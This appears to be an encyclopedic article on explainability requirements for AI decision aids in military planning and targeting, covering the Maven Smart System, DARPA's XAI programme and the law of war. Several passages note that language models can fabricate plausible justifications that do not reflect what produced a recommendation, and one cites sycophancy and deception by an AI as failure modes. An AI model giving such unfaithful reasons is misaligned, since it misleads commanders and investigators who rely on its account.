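# Explainability requirements for AI decision support in military command

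## Command decisions and the AI systems that now advise on them

An AI decision support system, or AI decision aid, is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform, rank or recommend options to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use these aids to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. An explainability requirement is a rule or demand that such an aid give its users reasons for its advice. Many officials, lawyers and researchers support these requirements because they believe a commander should not act on a recommendation without some understanding of where it came from. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, raise related questions but are a separate subject.

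The requirements for an explanation depend on the decision it supports. Headquarters use AI mainly to help plan operations, over hours or days, and to help approve individual strikes, sometimes within minutes.

### Planning an operation

A brigade has several thousand soldiers. Its commander has a staff with sections for intelligence, operations, supply and other fields, run by an executive officer. In the US Army, this staff follows the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a publisher's summary of Army doctrine, describes it as a method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one candidate plan that the staff develops and compares with others before the commander chooses. The process has seven steps. Suppose a brigade has orders to cross a river and has two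 usable crossing sites, one in the north and one in the south.

1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff gathers maps and reports, the executive officer divides up the available time, and the commander gives some first guidance.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order demands, what forces the brigade has, and which facts it lacks and will have to assume. The intelligence officer describes the ground and what the enemy could do on it. The commander approves a restated mission and sets out the intent behind it.
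3. Course of action development. The staff drafts plans that differ in substance, here a northern crossing and a southern one.
4. Course of action analysis, or war-gaming. Staff officers play each plan through move by move. The operations officer moves the brigade, the intelligence officer answers as the enemy, and a recorder notes losses, delays and the points at which the commander would face a further decision.
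5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores each plan against criteria such as speed or exposure to artillery. Many staffs use a table for this: they give each criterion a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
6. Course of action approval. The staff recommends a plan. The commander accepts it, changes it, picks another or sends the staff back to start again.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the chosen plan into a written order and briefs the units that will carry it out.

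Other NATO armies plan in a similar way. The handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO centre for civil-military cooperation, also begins its tactical planning process with receipt of the mission. How well the process works depends on the people using it. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook of best practice, compares the method to a weapon that needs a crew and takes time and training to master. Units short of time often leave steps out.

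When a staff does follow the steps, it leaves a record of its assumptions, war games and scores. Anyone can redo the sum in the comparison table. It is harder to find out why speed got twice the weight of exposure to artillery, because that was a judgment and the table holds only the resulting number.

### Approving a strike

The cycle for a single strike is shorter. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, practised it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter them to those that are lawful and valid, prioritise these, assign them to firing units and fire. Intelligence analysts review the imagery and pass their work to the officers who choose targets. A request then goes up the chain of command to someone who has the authority to approve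 it and bears legal duties for the attack. After the unit fires, the analysts assess the damage.

Without software, the staff does most of this work by hand, including matching munitions to targets and asking for permission. Probasco notes that errors can enter at each handover. The person who approves the strike usually has not seen the raw data, only a summary made by other people or, now, partly by software.

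### Four kinds of software, opaque in different ways

AI decision aids can be used at nearly every step of both procedures. During mission analysis and at the start of the strike cycle, they fuse data from many sensors into one picture and identify objects in it. Later in the strike cycle, they nominate targets and rank the weapons that could hit them. During planning, they can generate courses of action, test them against a simulated enemy and draft orders. Most of these functions rely on four techniques, each of which presents a different obstacle to users who want to know why the system produced a particular output.

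Rule-based software applies conditions and formulas that engineers wrote down. A program that ranks aircraft for a strike by distance and remaining fuel can work this way, and so can a digital version of the staff's comparison table. Someone who has the rules can trace any result back through them. In practice this can be difficult, because there may be thousands of rules, the supplier may keep them secret, and the engineer who set a particular threshold may not have recorded why.

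Trained classifiers sort inputs into categories such as "truck" or "rocket launcher". Engineers show the program many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program labels the images correctly. The trained classifier then outputs a label and usually a confidence score. Even an engineer who can read every one of those internal numbers will not find a statement such as "it has launch tubes" among them, so secrecy is not the main problem. Users may therefore notice a fault only from its effects. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance had dropped as the weather changed, and the developers then worked with the soldiers to improve it.

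A third kind of aid learns to plan by simulation. The program plays a simulated battle repeatedly, receives a reward for good outcomes, and learns to choose the moves that led to them. Its choice of plan is based on more simulated battles than any staff officer could review, and it also depends on how the simulated enemy behaves. A report by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. In a river crossing, the speed of the current is a physical prediction, while the enemy's reaction is a prediction about people. A simulator will give figures for both that look equally reliable on a screen.

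Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text to continue a text plausibly. They can answer questions, summarise reports and propose courses of action, and unlike the other three they will give reasons whenever a user asks. A model produces these reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, with no guarantee that they match what led to the recommendation, even though they make language models seem the least opaque of the four. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. That adds to automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.

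### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, combines several of these techniques. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir has been the main contractor since.

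The user works on a map. In 2024, the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. The user selects one, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Language models, added later, answer analysts' questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. The user can see some of the basis for the weapon ranking, because the screen shows distance and fuel, but a yellow box shows only where the model found a possible target.

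In the best-known staffing comparison, from Probasco, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, including the time needed to read any explanation.

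US forces have used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026, before the war, to more than 100,000 in September. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

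The largest claim comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his remark that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If each planner worked ten eight-hour days, he is claiming a cut from 4,000 hours of labour to four.

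These figures all measure output, not the share of targets that staff identified correctly, so they cannot support CSIS's view that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment. Some evidence suggests otherwise. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, and that press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so it is still unclear how much the software contributed to the error. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it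 had reduced harm.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing practice can speed up that kind of mistake. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They would need some basis for that judgment, and an explanation could be one.

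The language models inside Maven have changed since the war began. At the start, the system ran on Claude, made by Anthropic, the first company to put a leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic then refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Sankar's list from October, which Stan gives, covers the whole department: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some with openly available weights,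 such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose among them.

This matters more for explainability than the dispute behind it. Two officers who ask the same question through similar interfaces may get answers from different models, and a study of how well one model's stated reasons match its behaviour may not apply to the model that replaces it.

### Basic terms, and the river again

People often call such systems black boxes because they can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Explanation and transparency are two distinct remedies. An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output. Transparency is openness about the system in general, including its data, design, testing, current state and limits. A headquarters can have one without the other. For example, an analyst cannot learn from a classifier's full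 test report why it marked a particular roof.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output, and plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. These two qualities are easy to confuse.

The brigade's staff has drafted plans for both river crossings, and an AI decision aid recommends the northern site over the southern one with a score of 0.90. The meaning of that score depends on the software. In a rule-based aid, it could be a weighted total like the one in the staff's own table. In a classifier, it might be the confidence that the northern bank belongs to the category "suitable". If the aid learned by simulation, the score may mean that the brigade got across in nine out of ten simulated attempts. A language model may have written "0.90" only because a figure like that fitted the sentence.

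Now suppose the screen gives the firmer northern banks as a reason. An engineer officer who knows the river agrees that they are firmer, so the explanation is plausible. It is faithful only if the firmness of the banks raised the score. The score might instead be high because no enemy had been sighted in the north, where no drone had flown for two days. The commander would then have a convincing reason that is true of the banks, but no warning that nobody had looked for the enemy on the other side.

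## Who needs an explanation, and of what

Military software with a built-in explanation feature is older than the current generation of AI. In the early 2000s, the University of Southern California and a commercial games company, Quicksilver Software, built a training game for the US Army called Full Spectrum Command. Three of its developers, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, describe it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). The player played a captain commanding about 120 soldiers, planned an operation in a town and then watched computer-controlled platoons carry it out. The developers worried that players would think their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own mistakes.

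They therefore added a way to question the simulated soldiers during the after-action review, the discussion that follows a military exercise. The player could replay the mission, click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon, covering its mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The program answered by filling in prepared sentences from its log of each shot and each change of task during the mission. A typical answer was that 2nd platoon's mission was to clear a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

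A player could not find out why the perimeter came first, because the programmers had stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues suggested giving a later version the basic principles of tactics and having it work out its behaviour from them, so that it could retrace its reasoning when a player asked why.

The developers also removed an earlier set of questions about squads and smaller teams, partly so that captains would concentrate on their platoons and partly because the answers had exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Hiding this behaviour may have spared trainees some confusion, but an engineer or inspector would have wanted to see those answers. In a 2003 evaluation, 60% of the soldiers said the game had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanation feature, so they give no evidence that it helped.

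### DARPA's explainable AI programme

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, asked for proposals on explaining machine learning. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cites Full Spectrum Command among the older systems that researchers had made explainable. Such systems could list the steps of their reasoning, but they were expensive and brittle. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. DARPA wanted new techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its two examples of such users were an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged an activity for investigation and a test operator deciding how to use an autonomous system in future missions.

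*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), lists six questions a user would ask: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Answering the first two requires explaining one output. Most of the others concern the system in general, so a good test report might answer them better than any account of a single recommendation.

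DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told applicants to expect one kind of user, an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. Explanations did not have to suit different levels of experience, and the evaluators would not count processing time. These were reasonable simplifications for a research programme, but in a headquarters, what makes an explanation useful depends partly on who the user is and how much time is available.

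Eleven teams built explainable systems between 2017 and 2021, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), describes how the plans changed. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation and test it against the other teams' results, but this proved "a bridge too far", and the team delivered descriptive models instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every system on common problems, because it saw more value in trying many approaches in many fields. It did publish the software toolkit that the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had promised as the final delivery.

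About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 briefing by Gunning's successor, Turek, reports that they preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. About 85% of the participants took part unsupervised, for instance on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the findings may not apply to a brigade staff.

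By its end, the programme no longer assumed a single type of user. Turek distinguishes between developers, end users (including commanders) and regulators. Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution, and compare the problem to a doctor explaining the same diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a review board. In 2021 they judged that systems able to adapt explanations to a wide range of users were well beyond the state of the art. Language models can now reword their reasons for any reader on request, but the reworded reasons may still not reflect how the model reached its answer.

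### Six kinds of recipient

Researchers at IBM and Cardiff University, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence, proposed a more detailed scheme. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone who calls a system interpretable must say for whom. They name six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. One of their examples is an operation to kill or capture someone, in which software helps to find and recognise the target and a tribunal later examines the order.

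| Role | In the military example | What the person wants | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Staff of the coalition's forces and their contractors | To improve the system | Explanation and transparency |
| Operator | Military analysts | To put the right question to the system and pass on useful information | Explanation, and transparency if needed to ask good questions |
| Executor | The mission commander | To make a good decision | Explanation |
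| Decision-subject | The target, or whoever the system identifies as the target | To understand, contest or escape the decision | Explanation, sometimes transparency |
| Data-subject | Other people of interest and their associates, whose data trained the system | To know how others use the data | Transparency |
| Examiner | Members of the tribunal | To establish what happened and why | Explanation and transparency |

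The commander in this scheme receives information from the analysts and probably needs little transparency, by which Tomsett and colleagues mean openness about a system's inner workings and training data. Knowing the system's limits is more useful. A commander who knows that an algorithm gets worse in bad weather can discount a detection made in a storm, even without an explanation of it.

The interests of these people can also conflict. An explanation that helps a commander check an identification could help the enemy avoid detection next time, which is a reason to keep it secret. But the system may have mistaken someone else for the target. That person has the most to gain from contesting the identification but cannot do so, so any challenge has to come from the staff. Secrecy can also restrict explanations within a headquarters. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report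 by a US expert committee, notes that a system may have to withhold part of its rationale from a user who lacks the right clearance, and that nobody yet knows how this affects users.

Examiners place the heaviest technical demand on the system, which has to store each output with its explanation or be able to reproduce that explanation later. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this could take a lot of resources when a model keeps learning from new data. Replacing the model, as happened in Maven, causes a similar problem, because an investigator who put an old question to the new model would learn little about the old model's answer.

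People do not always fit one role. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes as too coarse and too static, since an auditor, for example, may want the same fine detail as an engineer. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues that cast doubt on the assumption that the groups are clearly distinct. A Maven user who orders a strike from the same screen is both operator and executor. A legal adviser who reviews a plan before the commander approves it fits none of the six roles well. The scheme is still a useful checklist for anyone writing a requirement, because "user" can refer to several people with different needs.

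### One explanation in three layers

If each recipient needs something different, a supplier could build a separate explanation for each. Members of the same research group proposed a single package from which people take what they need. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, divide it into three layers:

1. Traceability connects the explanation to the internal states of the model. It is meant to show that the system "did the thing right", and it mainly serves developers and researchers.
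2. Justification relates the input to the output in terms that people understand. It is meant to show that the system "did the right thing" in this case, and it serves developers and users.
3. Assurance refers to policy or other general knowledge to give people confidence that the system "does the right thing" beyond this case. It serves users and those concerned with ethics and accountability.

Each layer builds on the one before. Without the first, the second could be a plausible story that someone composed afterwards.

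*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) applies the idea to military intelligence. In its example, software watches video from a public marketplace and detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. It then fetches sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting. Together, the video and sound indicate a harmless local dance. The traceability layer would mark the movements and sounds that most affected the result. The justification layer would explain why these indicated a dance. For assurance, the system would show that it had evaluated both harmless and aggressive interpretations, and how uncertain the result remained.

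In this example, Preece and Cerutti expect that recognising the dance may take local knowledge that the software lacks, in which case it would pass the video and sound to an experienced person. The system could then explain why it raised the alarm, but only that person could justify calling it off, and an investigator would need both explanations.

Both papers illustrate the layers with invented cases and do not test them on users, so it is an open question whether a busy officer would open the right layer. Preece and colleagues warn that detailed explanations can overwhelm people. They also warn that explanations highlighting sensible-looking features can confirm what the reader already believes. To counter this, they propose adding counterfactual cases, which show how the output would change if the input were different.

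*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes an assistant for civilian air traffic controllers at single-runway airports. The assistant suggests an order for arriving and departing aircraft and attaches a short text to every change. Controllers can select parts of the display to see more detail. This keeps the first view short, but it relies on controllers noticing when they should look further. If the first view leaves out a fact that should cause doubt, they may have no reason to do so.

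### During the decision or after it

*Human-AI Teaming* distinguishes two kinds of information by their timing. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of the system's current task, its goals, the data it is using, its confidence and what it is likely to do next. Explainability is retrospective and gives the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation.

The National Academies committee believes that people who make decisions under time pressure will rely mainly on display transparency. A long explanation takes attention they cannot spare. It can still improve their mental model, their general idea of how the system behaves, and so help with later decisions. The committee adds that if a system keeps learning, its users' mental models will tend to become outdated, which makes current information on the display more important.

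The argument fits the strike cycle well. The Army's target pace would leave 72 seconds for each decision, which is enough time for a user to take in an image's age and a warning about poor visibility, but hardly enough to study how a classifier had weighed the image's pixels. But when a brigade plans over several days, the staff can read an explanation before the commander chooses, and the committee accepts that explanations can then affect the decision directly.

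Some evidence supports the case for display transparency. The committee cites a review of 15 studies in which more transparency reduced the problems people have when supervising automation from a distance. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants had to decide when to use a software agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to basic information raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty as well mostly helped participants catch bad advice, raising correct rejection by 14% but correct use by only another 2%.

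The same experiment makes the committee's distinction seem less clear, because the display included reasoning, which is an explanation in the ordinary sense. The important thing seems to be whether a person can absorb the information before acting, which may be possible with a one-line reason.

Others doubt that even a good display will help much in combat. The National Academies report cites a 2021 argument by Miller that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system while they use it. On this view, they have to learn about the system beforehand, in training and mission briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee left the dispute to future research. Depending on which position is right, an army may need better displays or more hours of training with the system, including practice on cases where it fails.

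### Differences by domain and tempo

Time is one of several conditions that change what explanation people need. In *Context is Everything*, the Dutch defence researchers Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue that general principles such as transparency mean different things in different operations. They compare underwater mine hunting with satellite operations. An underwater vehicle works with noisy signals and often has to classify an object at once, so its operators need confidence levels and explanations in real time. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, and its operators usually have hours or days to decide whether to move it out of another object's way, so they can trace the calculations and audit them in detail.

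Cyber defence is an extreme case. Software that blocks intrusions may act too quickly for anyone to review each action or read an explanation at the time. Meerveld and Lindelauf therefore place human control at an earlier stage, when people set limits on the software's actions, test whether its behaviour is predictable and make sure that they can trace it later.

To organise such differences, they combine five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) with five types of operation and three levels of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war, which gives 75 contexts. They acknowledge that many real missions fall into several at once. The domain itself also explains less than this count implies. In the comparison of sea and space, most of the difference comes from how noisy the data are, how long people have to decide and how serious an error would be. All three can change within one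 land operation. For example, a staff may spend a day comparing two crossing sites, then have ten minutes to choose again when the enemy destroys a bridge.

### Four questions about the river crossing

In the earlier example, the aid gave the northern site a score of 0.90 without showing that no drone had flown there for two days. Four people might have asked it for more information.

A planner on the brigade staff has a few hours to compare the two sites and asks what would have to change for the southern site to score higher. To answer, the aid would need to show how much each factor added to each site's score and recalculate the scores under different assumptions. Suppose the southern site scores 0.70, and the northern site's score drops from 0.90 to 0.55 when the planner assumes an enemy company is on the far bank. The planner now knows that the recommendation depends on there being no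 enemy company there, which nobody has checked, and can ask for a drone flight.

At the approval briefing, the commander has perhaps five minutes to consider the recommendation and needs to know which unchecked assumptions it depends on. One sentence would be enough: the last observation of the northern bank is two days old, and the aid has treated the lack of sightings as a lack of enemy. The planner's full table of factors would be a distraction unless the commander wanted to challenge one of them.

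The plan also calls for artillery fire on the far bank, where there is a village. The legal adviser therefore needs to know whether the score took account of the people who live there, and how recent the information about them is. The adviser could check the first from a list of the factors in the score, and the second from the source and date of the population data. If the list contained nothing about civilians, the adviser would know that the score of 0.90 did not reflect the harm the crossing might do to them, and the staff would have to assess that harm separately.

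Months later, after the crossing has gone badly, an investigator asks what the commander saw before approving the northern site and what information the aid had then. To answer, the investigator needs a dated record of the aid's input data, software version and score, the reasons shown on the screen, and any further details the staff opened. A new explanation, however clear, would be a poor substitute because the commander never saw it.

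## What the law of war and military policy require

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, contains no rule that a decision aid must explain its output. But it binds the people who plan and approve attacks, and some lawyers argue that these people cannot comply unless they know why a system made its recommendation. Several armed forces have also adopted AI policies that come closer to requiring explanations, though most do not require them.

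These texts carry different weight. Treaties and customary law bind states, and a commander who seriously violates them can face prosecution. The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts its basic targeting rules as customary law. A defence ministry's policy binds the ministry's staff until the ministry changes it. NATO's principles for AI are political commitments, as is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023. Other well-known demands are still proposals. In September 2025, for example, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Australia was not among them, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional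 discussion.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Suppose the brigade in the river example wants to shell a building in the village on the far bank because an AI decision aid has identified the building as an enemy command post. Three rules apply to the attack.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. This is fairly easy with a tank but harder with a man carrying a radio, because a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

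Proportionality applies once the staff has found a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one into the other, so if the staff expects three villagers to die, the commander has to weigh their deaths against how much destroying the command post would affect the crossing. That effect would be small if the enemy had already begun to withdraw.

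Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must verify that the target is a military objective and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I adds a duty of "constant care" in all military operations, so the staff should already consider the village when it compares the two crossing sites. The word "feasible" allows for emergencies, when a commander may have no time for another drone flight. But a headquarters that chooses to approve hundreds of targets a day creates some of its own time pressure. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an analysis of bills before the US Congress, reports that non-governmental organisations fear AI-enabled operations may move too fast for armed forces to take every feasible precaution.

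### Whether the rules presuppose an explanation

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that all three rules depend on explainability. He is less concerned about secrecy or users' lack of technical training than about how neural networks work. He argues that their calculations are so unlike human thought that a person could not understand even a complete trace of them.

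On distinction, Sullivan cites a US Navy handbook that tells combatants to make an "honest determination", from the facts available at the time, of whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. A commander can hardly do this with facts that only the software has processed. On proportionality, he accepts that AI may estimate civilian harm accurately, but military advantage changes with the course of the campaign, and Germany has stated that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. A commander who let a black box weigh harm against advantage would not know how it had done so. On precautions, he argues that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection and how much each piece counted.

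The argument combines knowledge of the evidence about a target with knowledge of how the software turned that evidence into a recommendation, but a commander could have one without the other. Distinction clearly requires knowing the evidence. If the aid shows a photograph of antennas on the roof taken that morning and a log of radio traffic from the building, an analyst can check both, and the commander can form a judgment without knowing how the classifier weighed them. Commanders already rely on analysts' summaries in much the same way. But if the screen shows only a yellow box and a confidence score, the commander has no evidence to judge, and Sullivan's objection holds until the staff finds some.

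The proportionality rule limits what a commander may delegate. If software estimates that a strike would kill three civilians, the commander can weigh that estimate against the expected military advantage. To do so, the commander needs to know what the estimate covers, such as whether it includes people sheltering in cellars, and how accurate earlier estimates were. If the software instead displayed the word "proportionate" and the commander accepted it, no person would have weighed the expected harm against the advantage. An explanation of how the software reached that verdict would help only if the commander used it to do that weighing.

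Sullivan is right that verification requires knowing the evidence, but an explanation from the same software cannot verify its output. If a classifier has labeled a water tank as a radar, a faithful explanation will highlight the water tank. The explanation can show an analyst where to look, but a person still has to check what the object is.

The article on The Cove reflects this in its advice to Australian officers. It describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model at 2.47 am, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The author proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask, none of which is about how the model works. The first is whether the staff can identify the target as lawful from verification it holds "independent of the AI", and another is where the data came from.

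Staff may have an explanation but too little time for such a check. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Israeli staff had approved targets from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Cove notes that the Israeli military disputed the magazine's figures and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the 20-second figure is right, staff had too little time to verify anything, however clearly the software explained itself.

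### Test results and tainted decisions

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, is more open to black boxes. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he poses ten questions that arose from a legal conference at US Cyber Command. One is whether good test results justify using a system if nobody knows how it turns inputs into outputs. He worries that the system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

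He leaves the question open but says testers would need to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will encounter in its intended use. In early tests of Maven, according to Just Security, the system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A commander who saw only an average figure would not know about that drop.

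Boothby also wants testers to check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. He says they need a complete list of what can go wrong, from corrupted software and hacking to sycophancy and deception by the AI. This requirement is probably too strict, because nobody could show that such a list was complete. Linked systems, such as those in Maven, make the task harder because testers might understand each system and still be unable to explain what they produce together.

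Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set a threshold for each use. On a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten. Most other uses of force would need a high score, but a system could be lawful without being fully explainable.

He also asks whether an unexplained output "taints" the decision of a person who relies on it. He leans towards no, because the state has the duty to decide whether a system is acceptable. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. Commanders may then assume that a system issued to them complies with the law, and may use it within the limits set by the review and the accompanying instructions.

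This protects a commander's decision to use the system but does not extend to every recommendation it makes, just as lawfully issuing a rifle does not make every shot lawful. The commander in the river example may assume that the system is fit for finding command posts, but must still judge whether this building is one.

The protection also depends on the system staying roughly as it was when the state reviewed it. Boothby says that a change in how forces intend to use a weapon calls for new legal advice. Legal scholars are debating whether the same applies when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model inside a decision aid. The Cove recommends that Australia require a new review for such changes. Under that rule, replacing Claude in Maven would have required a new review.

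Boothby accepts that people also make mistakes, and will probably make more as war speeds up. He suggests that people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, but that this may be impossible with an AI error. His argument assumes that commanders can accurately say where their own reasoning went wrong.

### The reasonable commander

The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A well-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to destroy buildings across northern Norway as they retreated in 1944, because he believed that Soviet forces were close behind. They were not, and a US military tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had been unnecessary. But it acquitted him on that charge in 1948, because the situation as it had appeared to him could honestly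 have led him to think the destruction necessary.

An attacker's judgment must be reasonable as well as honest. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Sullivan notes that Canada likewise expects an attacker's view of the military advantage to be honest and reasonable. The available information includes an AI decision aid's recommendation and anything the commander knows about the aid's reliability. A reasonable commander would give less weight to a score of 0.94 after learning that the system does badly in snow.

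This standard does not require a commander to state a rationale when making the decision, and a well-written rationale does not make an unreasonable attack lawful. Reasons become important when someone questions the attack because, as Sullivan points out, its legality often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. Rendulic gave his explanation to the tribunal years after the order, and the judges compared it with what he had known.

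To make that comparison, an investigator needs to know what information the commander had, including any that came from software. Investigators may not be able to find this out now. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

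A rule that an AI decision aid must give reasons for every recommendation would be stricter than the legal standard for the commander who receives the recommendations. The rule could still be sensible, because a commander, unlike an AI, can be questioned by an inquiry afterwards and punished by a court. But its supporters have to defend it as good policy, since it does not follow from how the law treats people.

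### What current policies ask for

An explainability requirement could mean at least three things: that the system gives reasons for each output, that others can audit how it was developed, or that users have enough training to understand it. The most prominent texts mainly concern the last two.

| Policy | Central wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles (2021) | AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | General understanding and traceability, with no express duty to give reasons for each output |
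| Political Declaration (2023) | Methods, data, design procedures and documentation must be "transparent and auditable" | Auditable development, with a separate commitment to train users |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Human judgment and realistic testing, for weapon systems |
| British policy (2022 and 2024) | "Appropriate human oversight", with outputs that the relevant people understand | Users who understand outputs, and systems designed to help them |
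| Australia's Defence AI Policy (2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Legal review and controls, with no operational standard for AI recommendations |

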